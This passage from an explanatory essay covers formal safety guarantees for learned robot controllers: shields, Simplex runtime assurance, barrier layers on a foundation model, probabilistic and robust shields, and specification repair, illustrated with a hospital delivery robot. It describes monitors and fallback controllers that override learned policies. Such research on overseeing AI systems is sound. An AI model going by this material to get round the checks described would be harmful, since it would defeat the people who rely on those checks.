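- The front car stops after 20² / 16 = 25 metres.

The required gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. At 20 m/s, that is two seconds, the gap many driving instructors recommend.

The check takes one line of arithmetic, and it works for any learned driving policy. While the gap is larger than d, the check doesn't restrict the policy. Once the gap shrinks to d, the rear car has to brake within its response time. If both cars behave as assumed, the rear car can't hit the front one, however badly the policy would have driven on its own.

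The result depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. If the rear car could also reliably brake at 8 m/s², a 13-metre gap would be enough. If its tyres are worn and it manages only 3 m/s², it needs 59 metres, and a car that kept a 40-metre gap could cause a crash. The rule is about responsibility, as its name suggests, so a car that follows it perfectly can still be hit by somebody else.

### A barrier beneath a foundation model

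A robot arm can have a hard limit enforced at a level below the foundation model. *VLSA* tests this with π0.5, a model that turns camera images and an instruction in everyday language into movements. A second model identifies the object in the scene most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. Depth cameras locate the object, and a program draws one ellipsoid around it and another around the gripper.

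The distance between the ellipsoids serves as a barrier function. If a proposed movement would reduce this distance too quickly, the layer replaces it with the most similar movement that wouldn't. This takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, about 2% of the time the foundation model needs to propose the movement.

The benchmark had 1,600 simulated runs, with everyday objects placed near the target or directly in the arm's path.

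| Movements available | Runs without a collision, π0.5 alone | With the layer | Tasks completed, π0.5 alone | With the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the gripper | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Shifting and rotating it | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The layer made the arm much safer and also helped it finish more tasks, because an arm that has knocked something over often can't reach its target afterwards. But on the longest tasks, when the gripper could also rotate, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the layer.

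*VLSA* includes a proof that the gripper never hits the obstacle, yet there were collisions in 22% to 31% of the runs with the layer. The theorem assumes that the software has picked the right obstacle and drawn an ellipsoid around all of it. The software sometimes picked the wrong object or put it in the wrong place. To reduce noise, it also removes the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which can remove part of the object. The rest of the arm has no protection, so the elbow can hit something while the gripper stays clear.

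The geometry was easy to formalise, but deciding which objects count as hazards required the same kind of judgement as deciding what is appropriate. The lower-level proof relied on a learned model for that judgement.

Corsi and colleagues split the robot's controller in two. A large foundation model processes the images and instructions and condenses them into a short list of numbers. A small network, with two layers of 32 neurons, receives this list together with readings from dedicated safety sensors, such as a laser scanner, and chooses the movement. A verifier looks for regions of sensor readings in which the small network never chooses a forbidden movement, whatever numbers the foundation model provides. In those regions, the robot will not break the safety rule even if the foundation model's interpretation of the scene is wrong.

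The verifier certified 78.9% of the possible inputs for one version of the indoor robot and 91.2% for another, and a shield covers the rest. In simulation, the shielded robots never broke their safety rules, while the second indoor version broke them in 2.7% of runs without the shield. A physical robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield but collided in 27.8% of runs without it. It reached its goal equally often in both cases.

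Eighteen runs without a collision rule out only collision rates above about 15%, with 95% confidence. The certificate isn't absolute either, because the verifier works by sampling. For the simulated robots, Corsi and colleagues set it to allow errors in up to 0.5% of the certified region.

They also acknowledge that their method covers only rules about what the safety sensors measure. It can keep a robot from hitting a table, but it can't express a rule against putting a glass near the table's edge.

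These systems suggest that the original argument sorts rules by the wrong property. Both levels have some rules that a program can state in measurable terms and others that need judgement:

| Level | Rule with measurable terms | Rule that needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | No kitchen between the isolation ward and disinfection | Accept only appropriate errands |
| Operational | Always leave enough distance to brake | Don't crowd people |

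Proof suits the rules in the table's middle column, whichever level they belong to. For the rules in the right column, the hospital has to rely on learning or people. The hospital robot seemed to need proof at the upper level and learning at the lower level because its two rules happened to come from opposite corners of the table.

Some rules need both a learned model and a symbolic record. *LLM Agentic System Safety Requires Hybrid Alignment* gives the example "do not facilitate weapons production". The learned model must recognise which pieces of information are dangerous in combination, and the symbolic record must track what the agent has already given the user in earlier sessions. If the two don't exchange this information, the system can fail even when each works correctly.

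### Simplex and runtime assurance

Verifying a learned controller is often impractical, but engineers can avoid having to do it. The Simplex architecture, which Grosvenor and colleagues trace to work by Lui Sha in 2001, has three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has verified
- a simple fallback controller that somebody has
- a decision module that hands control to the fallback when the system gets close to the edge of its safe region

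Suppose the hospital robot has a top speed of 1 m/s, can brake at 1 m/s² and must stay half a metre away from a person standing still. The fallback is to brake as hard as possible, which stops the robot from top speed in 0.5 metres. The decision module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, so the robot may travel another 0.1 metres before the next check. The module therefore has to switch to the fallback when the distance drops below 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1 metres. If the threshold were 1.0 metre, the robot could be just outside it at one check and too close to stop half a metre away by the next.

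Engineers have to prove that the fallback is safe from every state in which it might take over, and that the module always switches early enough. Neither proof depends on the learned controller, so the hospital could install a new network every week without repeating them. If it relied on a record of collision-free deliveries instead, it would need a new record for each network.

Simplex is one form of runtime assurance, which means watching a system in operation and overriding it before it becomes unsafe. Simplex hands over control entirely, while a shield usually replaces single actions and a barrier layer like the one in *VLSA* adjusts them slightly. Engineers have since used runtime assurance for aircraft and spacecraft, according to Grosvenor and colleagues.

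It is hard to find a fallback that is always safe. Stopping usually works for a delivery robot, but not if it stops in front of a resuscitation team, and an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air. The decision module also depends on its sensors, so it won't switch to the fallback for a patient on the floor if the scanner misses them.

The same design works for plans. The hospital could let a language model schedule the robot's errands and switch to a fixed timetable of approved rounds whenever a schedule fails its check or isn't ready in time. Some medicine would arrive late under the timetable, but the robot would still obey the infection rule.

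### A check on every consequential action

If both levels can cause harm, one solution is to check actions where they take effect. GURU's rules engine does this for every consequential action, whichever agent proposed it. Depending on the rule, a violation blocks the action, lowers its priority, triggers a fallback or brings in a human. The rules engine has the same role as the decision module in Simplex, but for a whole hierarchy of agents.

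Such a check catches a harmful action whichever level the mistake came from, but it may catch it late. If the hospital robot had only this kind of check, it could arrive at the kitchen door contaminated, with lunches due in five minutes, and be refused entry. A check of the whole plan would have sent it through the disinfection room on the way, so that it could deliver the lunches on time.

Grosvenor and colleagues work for MSBAI, which develops GURU, so they have an interest in its success. Their main result is about simulations of airflow around aircraft, which are usable only if they converge, meaning that the calculations settle on a stable answer. On aircraft shapes new to the system, the share of simulations that converged rose from under 1% to 74%, over 100 cases with one attempt each.

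This is a large improvement, but it comes from the whole workflow. MSBAI had also improved the program that divides the space around the aircraft into cells, and trained models to choose better settings. In an earlier experiment, switching off only the symbolic rules lowered the share of the aircraft's surface with sufficiently fine cells from 98% to 85%. Switching off two of the learned components, one at a time, lowered it by 23 and 18 percentage points, so the rules were useful but not the most important part. That experiment used an older cell generator, and MSBAI has not repeated it with the new one. Because a poor simulation wastes computer time rather than injuring anyone, these figures are better evidence about usefulness than about safety.

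GURU's simulated aircraft teams are more relevant to where to put the proof, because their design comes close to the original argument. A slow upper level chooses a course of action for the team, and symbolic rules reject any option that lacks enough active aircraft or radio connections. Lower levels turn the choice into movements. The lower controller is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, but it treats separation only as one goal to weigh against others, such as progress towards the target and smooth flight.

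MSBAI compared two successive rounds of training on the same simulated worlds. A mission counted as a success if at least half of the team reached the target area.

| Training round | Worlds with a successful mission | Worlds with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.561 | 0.021 |
| Later | 0.695 | 0.039 |

As the team got better at its mission, the share of worlds with a collision nearly doubled. The upper-level rules could not prevent this because they govern the choice of tactics, and a tactic the rules allow can still make two aircraft collide. Grosvenor and colleagues explain that collisions can rise with performance because separation is encouraged by a penalty rather than enforced as a verified constraint, and they plan to make it a constraint.

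MSBAI changed the training between the two rounds but not how the controller treats separation, and it did not test a hard constraint. We therefore can't tell how many collisions such a constraint would have prevented, or how many missions would have failed because of it. The results do show that operational accidents can increase even when strategic choices are checked.

### What cheaper proofs change

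There used to be a simple practical argument that operational behaviour is too complex for proof. Proofs took experts years, so they were feasible only for small systems. That argument became much weaker in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its language model Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

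The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults by running programs on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Anthropic turned these tests into theorems about every possible input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and that they apply to a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the program ends normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, an established proof checker, confirmed them. The work took a few weeks.

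The number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The five people in the hospital corridor had only about 3 × 10²⁴ combinations of position and direction, a 25-digit number. A large number of situations is therefore a good reason not to list them one by one, but it doesn't rule out a proof.

The main obstacle is that nobody has exact rules for the corridor. A processor does what its designers specified, so a model of it can be precise. "Does not crash" is also a clear requirement, and the existing tests had already expressed it. Nobody has a comparable description of how a visitor on crutches will move, or an agreed definition of crowding. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for the company Runtime Verification, make a similar point about software in general in *The proof is in the spec*. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves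 to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions.

The difference between code and behaviour matters most for a neural network. Claude might be able to prove that the program running the robot's steering network never crashes, but the network could still steer the robot into a patient even if the program made no calculation errors. Proving properties of the network's outputs is a separate problem, and Corsi and colleagues report that existing verifiers can handle only networks far smaller than a modern foundation model, so they verified a network with 64 neurons in its two layers and did not verify the large one.

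So the premise about complexity applies only to rules that nobody can state, surroundings that nobody can model and networks too large to verify. Much of the operational level consists of ordinary code and simple physics, which the premise doesn't cover.

Machine-written proofs may help most with the trusted parts of a system, such as the fallback controller, the decision module and the rules engine. These are usually ordinary programs, and engineers have had good reason to keep them small because every additional line made them harder to verify. With machine-written proofs, the hospital robot's fallback could pull into the nearest doorway to let a bed pass instead of just stopping, and a proof could establish that its code performs the manoeuvre exactly as specified. Somebody would still have to test whether the robot's brakes and sensors work as well as the manoeuvre requires.

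## Guarantees against flexibility

A hospital robot that stays parked in the pharmacy obeys the infection rule and never gets in anybody's way. It would pass every safety check described so far, but it delivers no medicine. Engineers therefore have to judge a check by what it lets the robot do as well as by what it prevents. They can measure this flexibility in three ways:

- permissiveness, the share of the controller's chosen actions that the check lets through
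- task success under the check, the share of deliveries the robot completes while the check is on
- the ability to cope when an assumption fails, meaning how much safety and task success remain once the surroundings depart from the model

A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on another. The robot takes about 1,440 actions per delivery. If a shield allows all but the last, which would take the robot into the right room, permissiveness is 99.9% and task success is zero.

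### Why safety and completion need separate guarantees

The parked robot satisfies the infection rule, G( i → (¬k W d) ), because it never visits the isolation ward and i is never true. The promise that every order eventually arrives has a different form:

G( order → F delivered )

Logicians call this a liveness specification. Like the "until" version of the infection rule, it is never violated at a definite moment, so an ordinary shield would not interfere with a robot that does nothing.

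A shield can at least stop the robot from making completion impossible. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) compute shields from specifications that contain both safety rules and goals. Their shield also blocks any action that would let the environment keep the system from its goals for ever. They prove that the goals stay achievable from every state the system visits, but the shield doesn't force the system to achieve them. The robot could circle the laundry all day, even though it could always reach the general ward. To guarantee the delivery, a designer also needs a mechanism that makes the robot go there, such as a time limit after which a synthesised plan takes over from the learned policy.

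### Accepting some risk

A strict shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. In a corridor full of people, that may be nearly every action. The obvious way to loosen it is to allow small risks, for example any action with at most a 0.001 chance of a collision. But if the robot takes 1,000 such actions and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision is

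1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The robot takes ten actions a second and arrives in 100 seconds, so the trip takes 1,000 actions. A risk limit of 0.001% per action would keep the total below 1%, but it would also forbid a single action with a 0.5% risk on an otherwise risk-free trip. The hospital cares about the risk of the whole trip, so the limit should apply to that.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, study whether a shield can enforce such a limit. They start from δ-shields, a common design that blocks an action if it is much riskier than the safest one available. δ-shields give no guarantee for the whole run, because a controller can take one tolerable risk after another. Heck and colleagues then prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a small MDP in which no shield both keeps every policy within the limit and leaves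 every safe policy unchanged.

The proof also applies to the hospital robot. Suppose traffic sends the robot into the east corridor on half of its trips and the west corridor on the other half. Each corridor has a careful route with no risk and a shortcut with a 2% chance of a collision, and the hospital accepts a risk of up to 1% per trip. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the east corridor has a risk of 0.5 × 2% = 1%, which is allowed, and so is a policy that takes it only in the west. A policy that takes the shortcut in both corridors has a risk of 2%, which exceeds the limit.

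The robot is in the east corridor and about to take the short cut. If the shield blocks the robot, it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If the shield lets the robot through, it has to block the short cut in the west, which interferes with the second policy, and that policy is safe too. Whether the shield should block the robot depends on what the robot would have done in the other corridor, but the shield can observe only the corridor the robot is in.

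A designer therefore has to give up some safety or some flexibility. An optimistic shield assumes the robot would have been careful in the other corridor, so it never blocks a safe policy but lets some unsafe ones through. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the other corridor. It stays within the limit, but in the experiments it was about as restrictive as a strict shield. The compromise is to allow the short cut in only one corridor. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated if allowing any further policy would make it unsafe.

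The practical method builds towards a saturated shield from records of what the controller tries to do. It starts with only the safest actions and adds a recorded choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The online version does this between runs. Updating during a run would be unsafe, because the shield would add the eastern short cut on eastbound trips and the western one on westbound trips, and over many trips the robot would take both.

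The experiments used three grid worlds and a power-management task, with agents that ranged from greedy to timid. The table gives results for the greedy agent, which was trained without regard to safety.

| Task | Limit on violations | Actions allowed, strict shield | Actions allowed, δ-shield | Violations, δ-shield | Actions allowed, online shield | Violations, online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
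| Corridor with a pit | 5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Power management | 5% | 77.1% | 100% | 47.9% | 83.9% | 4.7% |
| Drone delivery, small grid | 20% | 20.7% | 100% | 24.0% | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 20% | 16.0% | 91.5% | 13.9% | 73.3% | 19.7% |

The δ-shield tended to behave either like a strict shield or like no shield. On the large grid it stayed within the limit and allowed more than the online shield did, but its design did not ensure that. In the corridor, no method gained anything at a limit of 5%. The online shield still answered at least 700 queries a second, which is fast enough for a robot that acts ten times a second. The online shield's guarantee depends on the model's probabilities being exactly right, and exact probabilities are not available for a hospital corridor.

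### When the probabilities are uncertain

Suppose the robot has driven down a corridor 100 times without a collision. The simplest estimate of the risk is zero, and a shield that relied on it would allow the corridor without restriction. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 0 to 3.6%. If the hospital wants 95% confidence that 45 such intervals all contain the true risk, the upper end rises to 7.2%. After 10,000 drives without a collision, that upper end would be 0.07%.

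*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from intervals like these. The shield allows only behaviour that stays within the limit under the worst probabilities an opponent could choose from those intervals.

The shield tracks a violation budget, the risk the robot may still take. Before each action, the learner also chooses how to divide the budget among the situations that might follow. With the east and west corridors, it can assign 2% to the east and 0 to the west, because 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 0 = 1%. If the data show only that the chance of going east is between 0.4 and 0.6, the worst case is 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, so the shield rejects this division.

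Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy their shield allows is safe and that, under certain conditions, the best safe policies remain available. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the learner has to commit before it observes which corridor it will be in, which gives the shield the information about the other corridor that an ordinary shield lacks.

The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. A shield that used simple estimates instead of intervals often earned high rewards, but it frequently broke the safety limit with small and moderate samples. The robust shields stayed within the limit. Their rewards were lower when data were scarce, but approached those of a shield with the true probabilities as the samples grew. In one version of Pacman,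 the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. Each configuration had only 15 evaluation runs, repeated with three random seeds, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the measured rates.

The samples came from a simulator, where dangerous actions harm nobody. Collecting data with a robot in a real building is harder, because a shield that blocks an action also prevents the robot from collecting data that might show the action is safe. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its shield continuously from new data and has to let the learner explore beyond what the current shield allows, which gives up some safety in order to learn more.

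### Proofs with adjustable parameters

When the hospital does know the equations of motion but not all the numbers in them, an expert can prove a rule for every possible value at once. An earlier section derived a safe distance for a robot that brakes at 1 m/s². For a robot that brakes at b or harder, the same argument gives

h = d − 0.5 − v² / (2b)

The proof works for any positive b, so the hospital can start with a cautious value and raise it later without a new proof. With b = 0.5, a robot travelling at 1 m/s has to start braking 1.5 metres from a person. If measurements show that b is at least 0.8, the distance falls to about 1.1 metres.

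Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, provide a programming language for such shields. The expert states the model, the unknown numbers and how the system can measure them. Proofs made in advance show that the control rule is safe whenever the bounds on the unknown numbers are correct. As the system runs, it uses noisy measurements to tighten those bounds.

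Each tightening carries a small chance of error, and a safety budget ε limits the total. Suppose 25 measurements of the robot's braking average 0.92 m/s², each with a standard error of 0.2. If the robot spends 0.001 of its budget, the lower bound is

0.92 − 3.09 × 0.2 / √25 ≈ 0.80

With only four measurements, it would be 0.61. The language prevents the system from reusing a measurement in a later update or choosing measurements by their values, since either would let it select measurements that look favorable by chance. Under these conditions, the system stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε.

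Feng and colleagues compared an adaptive shield with a version that could not learn and with no shield, using three tasks. A train had to stop in time on tracks of unknown slope, a robot had to find a bridge at night with a lamp, and an aircraft had to work out whether an approaching plane was also trying to avoid a collision.

| Task | Return, no shield | Return, adaptive shield | Return, fixed shield | Crashes in training, no shield |
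|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hill | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, smooth | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoidance | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987 |

Neither shield allowed a crash, in training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered most of the return that the fixed one lost. On the river task, the robot could not learn to cross without the adaptive shield. Shielding added at most 15% to the training time.

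The guarantees require expert work. The tasks involved 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or nearly so, and an experienced user could complete each of the others in under an hour. Someone also has to choose the correct form for the model. A bound on a constant can only get tighter, so if a cleaner mops the corridor after the robot has measured its brakes, the robot will rely on a value that is no longer correct. The language can handle a quantity that varies from place to place, but the expert has to state how fast it can vary.

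### When the environment breaks an assumption

A wrong number in a model is easier to correct than a wrong rule about what can happen. Georgescu and colleagues give the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high but must not run when there is methane, because it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the requirements contradict each other, and a shield built on that assumption has no defined behaviour.

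When the monitor in their system, RepairRL, detects a broken assumption, it pauses normal operation and a program repairs the specification. The program first weakens the assumption to fit what has happened, then tests whether a controller can still meet every requirement. If none can, it weakens a requirement too. For the mine, the repaired rule is that the pump must run when the water is high and there is no methane. The system then computes a new shield and resumes normal operation.

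Guaranteeing a goal may require an additional assumption. Georgescu and colleagues also required the high water to clear eventually, which no controller can ensure if the methane never goes away. They therefore had to assume that methane-free periods long enough for pumping keep recurring, a condition that an ordinary shield would have left unstated.

The agents trained in a mine where the original assumption held and were tested in one where it didn't. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Success means meeting the repaired specification.

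| Controller | Reward in the changed mine | Success in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learner trained under a cost limit (PPO-Lagrangian) | −691 | 1% |
| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with a repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The repairing shield replaced 19% of the learner's actions. In a second test, on the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen and dropped the requirement to reach some of the divers. The learner with the repairing shield never broke the oxygen rule and scored 59 points. Two learners trained under cost limits didn't break it either, but they scored 20 and 22. The learner with a fixed shield failed every time.

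Perfect success is less impressive than it sounds because the standard for success changed along the way. Under the repaired rule, a mine with both high water and methane may flood. Logic alone would also have allowed the opposite repair, which lets the pump run in methane whenever the water is high. An engineer can at least read the changes and object to them, though perhaps only after the system has acted on them.

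The monitor can detect only conditions that the specification can express. For example, it would not detect that the disinfectant had run out, because the robot's model has no label for that. Repair can also be slow for large specifications, and a robot that stops in a corridor while a program rewrites its rules needs a safe place to wait.

### Safe actions that leave no way to finish

A learned policy can fail to complete a delivery without breaking any rule. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, call an action a safe dead end if it passes the safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. A shield's safe set includes such actions because a robot stuck in front of a locked door, for example, is still safe.

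Their method, Feasible-Future Decoding, is for vision-language-action models whose weights stay fixed. The ideal version scores each possible action by multiplying the probability the policy gives it by the probability that the policy will then finish safely. (The full formula also weighs rewards and costs.) Suppose the hospital robot can turn into an empty side corridor or join the queue in the main one, and the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The side corridor ends at a door the robot can't open, and the policy usually keeps pushing until time runs out, so its chance of finishing safely is 0.05 from there, compared with 0.6 from the main corridor. The side corridor scores 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 and the queue scores 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the robot should join the queue. The result depends on the policy, since one that could turn the robot round might do well in the side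 corridor.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly while a robot is moving, so the practical version, VICS-G, uses recent history as a rough guide. It mostly leaves the policy's choices unchanged, but reconsiders an action if, for example, the robot has just tried it and failed or collided.

Nguyen and colleagues tested it on three simulated household tasks, each with an ordinary model and with one trained by the SafeVLA method. They compared it with the policy alone and with RCD, a method that checks only the safety of the next movement. They ran each combination 160 to 200 times and measured cost as the number of safety incidents.

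| Task and model | Success, policy alone | Success, RCD | Success, VICS-G | Cost, policy alone | Cost, RCD | Cost, VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, ordinary | 89.4% | 77.5% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, SafeVLA | 92.5% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find, ordinary | 78.0% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find, SafeVLA | 85.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
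| Fetch, ordinary | 48.8% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, SafeVLA | 57.0% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

Checking only the next movement reduced costs the most, but it lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points, and some of those low costs came from runs that ended early. VICS-G reduced costs by 2% to 58% and changed the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

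It is less clear that estimating future prospects caused the improvement. Nguyen and colleagues switched off only the term that does this, leaving the method's rules for recovering from failed attempts in place. Adding the term back lowered the average cost in four of the six settings, but on the ordinary search task it raised the cost and reduced success by three points. A version that simulated several continuations before one decision per run increased the share of fetching runs that succeeded without incident from 27.9% to 30.2%, or four more runs out of 172. The idea of a safe dead end is sound, but so far there is only modest evidence that a decoder can recognise one in time.

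### An emergency delivery through the kitchen

Sometimes every way to finish a task breaks a rule. Suppose the robot has just brought supplies to the isolation ward and still carries an antidote that a patient in the general ward needs within ten minutes. A burst pipe has flooded every corridor out of the isolation ward except the one to the kitchen. The robot is contaminated, so the infection rule forbids the only open route.

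The infection rule and the ten-minute deadline are compatible on a normal day. When they do conflict, the problem is what Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, call a situational conflict, in which the rules are coherent but no available action satisfies them all. They distinguish this from rules that contradict each other on paper, which designers can find and fix before deployment.

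The hospital can find some situational conflicts in advance by checking the rules together with the map. Six rooms have 15 direct connections, and if each can be open or closed, there are 32,768 patterns. Twelve combinations of room and contamination bring the total to 393,216 cases, few enough for a program to list every one in which an emergency delivery has no permitted route. But Jones and colleagues argue that nobody can anticipate all such interactions in an open environment. For example, the map doesn't record whether there is food in the kitchen, which matters a great deal here.

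If the robot refuses, the guarantee holds but the patient may die. The robot will refuse by default, because the planner finds no plan that passes the check. The only advantage of refusing is speed. The planner can determine in well under a second that no permitted route exists, so if the robot raises the alarm at once, people have almost the whole ten minutes to find another way.

The hospital could instead rank its rules, with emergencies above infection control. The robot would then drive through the kitchen without delay, even while cooks were preparing meals for patients with weak immune systems. It would also do this whenever somebody marked an ordinary order as urgent to get it sooner.

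Ranking rules does not resolve a conflict between two instances of the same rule, such as two emergencies at opposite ends of the building. Jones and colleagues simulated an uncrewed ship that has a duty to stop pirate attacks and faces four at once, with time to reach only one. Over 1,000 simulated cases, going to the nearest attack or to the most valuable ship did worse than weighting each ship's value by the chance of arriving in time, so the ship had to treat its duty as a cost-benefit calculation.

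In another of their scenarios, that calculation is the mistake. A ship with urgent orders to return to port searches for a sailor lost overboard while its fuel runs low. A policy that only balances the value of a rescue against the value of returning will sometimes turn back after it has spotted the sailor. Most people would find that unacceptable, although they might accept ending a search that had found nobody. A policy that never leaves a sailor it has spotted did nearly as well on both goals. No fixed ranking of "rescue" and "return" can express this preference, because it changes at the moment somebody sees the sailor. (Jones and colleagues did not survey anyone about these cases, so the claims about what people expect are their own judgement.)

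As a compromise between refusing and ranking, *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023) proposes weakening conflicting requirements temporarily and only as much as necessary, so that neither has to be dropped entirely. This suits requirements that can be partly met, such as a deadline or a distance. It helps little in the kitchen example, because the robot either enters the kitchen or doesn't.

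People can often find options that are missing from the model, so the program should show them exactly which constraints conflict. Solvers are good at this. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) describes a scheduling tool that shows users a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold, and lets them choose which to relax. The robot's message would be that it can't deliver within ten minutes while staying out of the kitchen and avoiding the flooded corridors. A nurse who reads this may realise that she can change her gown and gloves and carry the antidote through the kitchen herself. Jones and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the ship sends a small drone to mark a drifting object so that the ship can deal with pirates first.

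Asking takes time, and at three in the morning there may be nobody to answer. The hospital therefore still has to rank the rules beforehand, by deciding what the robot does if nobody answers within two minutes.

The last possibility is a learned exception, a model trained on past cases in which staff did or didn't break the rule. It could account for details that nobody thought to write down. But if such conflicts arise twice a year, five years of records would contain only ten examples to train on. Mistakes would also be hard to notice. If the model wrongly detected an emergency in one of every 1,000 deliveries, it would do so about once every five days at 200 deliveries a day. And if the model can override the infection rule by itself, the proof of the rule no longer limits how often a contaminated robot enters the kitchen.

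The hospital can keep a proof by writing the exception into the specification. Let c mean that the robot is contaminated, and let x be true only while a named member of staff has authorised a single crossing:

G( (k ∧ c) → x )

A contaminated robot may be in the kitchen only during an authorised crossing. A learned model can help by drafting the request and suggesting whom to call, but it can't set x. This guarantee is weaker than the original rule, and it moves some responsibility to whoever answers the phone. For a conflict that is rare, serious and hard to foresee, it is probably the best of these options, provided the hospital treats the kitchen as contaminated afterwards and has decided what happens when nobody answers.

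The table sets this option beside the other ways of loosening a check.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict shield | No violations | The model includes everything the environment can do | May block most actions |
| Risk limit per step | Nothing about the whole run | The model's probabilities are right | Small risks add up |
| Whole-run shield | A limit on the chance of any violation in a run | The model's probabilities are exactly right | Blocks some safe policies and needs records to become permissive |
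| Robust shield | The same limit, with a stated confidence | The samples represent the real system | Many samples, and great caution until they exist |
| Adaptive shield | Safety for the whole run with probability at least 1 − ε | The form of the model is right and the unknowns don't drift | Expert modelling and proofs |
| Specification repair | The repaired rules | The monitor can detect the broken assumption in time | The repaired rules may demand less |
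| Feasible-Future Decoding (VICS-G) | Nothing formal | Recent failures are a guide to future ones | Sometimes a small loss of task success |
| Authorised exception | No unauthorised violations | The authorisation is genuine and somebody answers in time | Delay, and the harm from authorised violations |

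## The comparison with fast and slow thinking

A controller with a slow upper level and a fast lower level resembles a popular account of the human mind. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described two systems. System 1 works quickly and without effort, as when a nurse recognises a colleague's face, while System 2 works slowly and takes concentration, as when she calculates a dose. Many designers of AI systems cite the book, and some treat the resemblance as a reason to build machines with two parts.

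### Dual-process theory

Psychologists call the general idea dual-process theory. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) traces the branch on reasoning and decisions to the 1970s and 1980s, including a 1975 paper by Peter Wason and Evans. Stanovich used the labels System 1 and System 2 in 1999, but he and Evans now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes, because "System 1" suggests a single system in the brain, whereas the fast processes are a mixed collection.

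In their definition, a Type 1 process runs by itself and doesn't need working memory, the small store that holds information while a person thinks. A Type 2 process needs working memory and allows hypothetical thinking. For example, a nurse might ask herself how the robot would get to the laundry if the main corridor were closed. To answer, she has to imagine that the corridor is closed without believing that it is.

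On this account, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 processes may or may not change. Other psychologists disagree. Steven Sloman, for example, proposes that both types run in parallel and compete.

### What the critics dispute

Popular versions of the theory also contrast fast with slow thinking, unconscious with conscious, effortless with effortful, and biased with correct. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that these features do not reliably occur together. They also found two-system theories conceptually unclear and the evidence for them insufficient.

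*The Mythical Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018) disputes the idea that one type of process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, while the other is the opposite in all four respects. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 combinations, and the theory names only two of them. Practised typing is a simple example of a combination it leaves out. The typist means to write a word and can stop at any moment, but her fingers find the keys with little effort and she couldn't tell you which finger typed the last letter.

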